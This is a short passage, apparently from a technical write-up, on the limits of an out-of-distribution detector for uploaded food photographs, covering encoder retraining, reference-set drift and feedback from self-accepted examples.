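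The experiments used precomputed features from a fixed encoder. They don't show what happens if the developer retrains the encoder. Retraining would also make the stored features and reference scores outdated.

The reference set must also match current ID data. In the experiments, it consisted of held-out examples from the same test data as the stream, and a deployed system may not have such examples. If winter light raises all the scores in the running example by 0.5, the share of food photographs with p-values low enough for possible admission rises from 0.6% to about 2.2%, or from 0.4 to 1.4 photographs per batch. Mistaken admissions would still not lead to further ones, but there could be more of them, and the false-alarm rate would rise too. Balachandran proposes the label-free threshold correction for this situation, although it weakens detection, as already described.

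New reference examples would solve the problem if someone confirmed that they were food. If they came from uploads the detector had accepted, its mistakes would again influence what it accepted later. A missed selfie in the reference set would make the next selfie look more ordinary, and so more likely to be added too.
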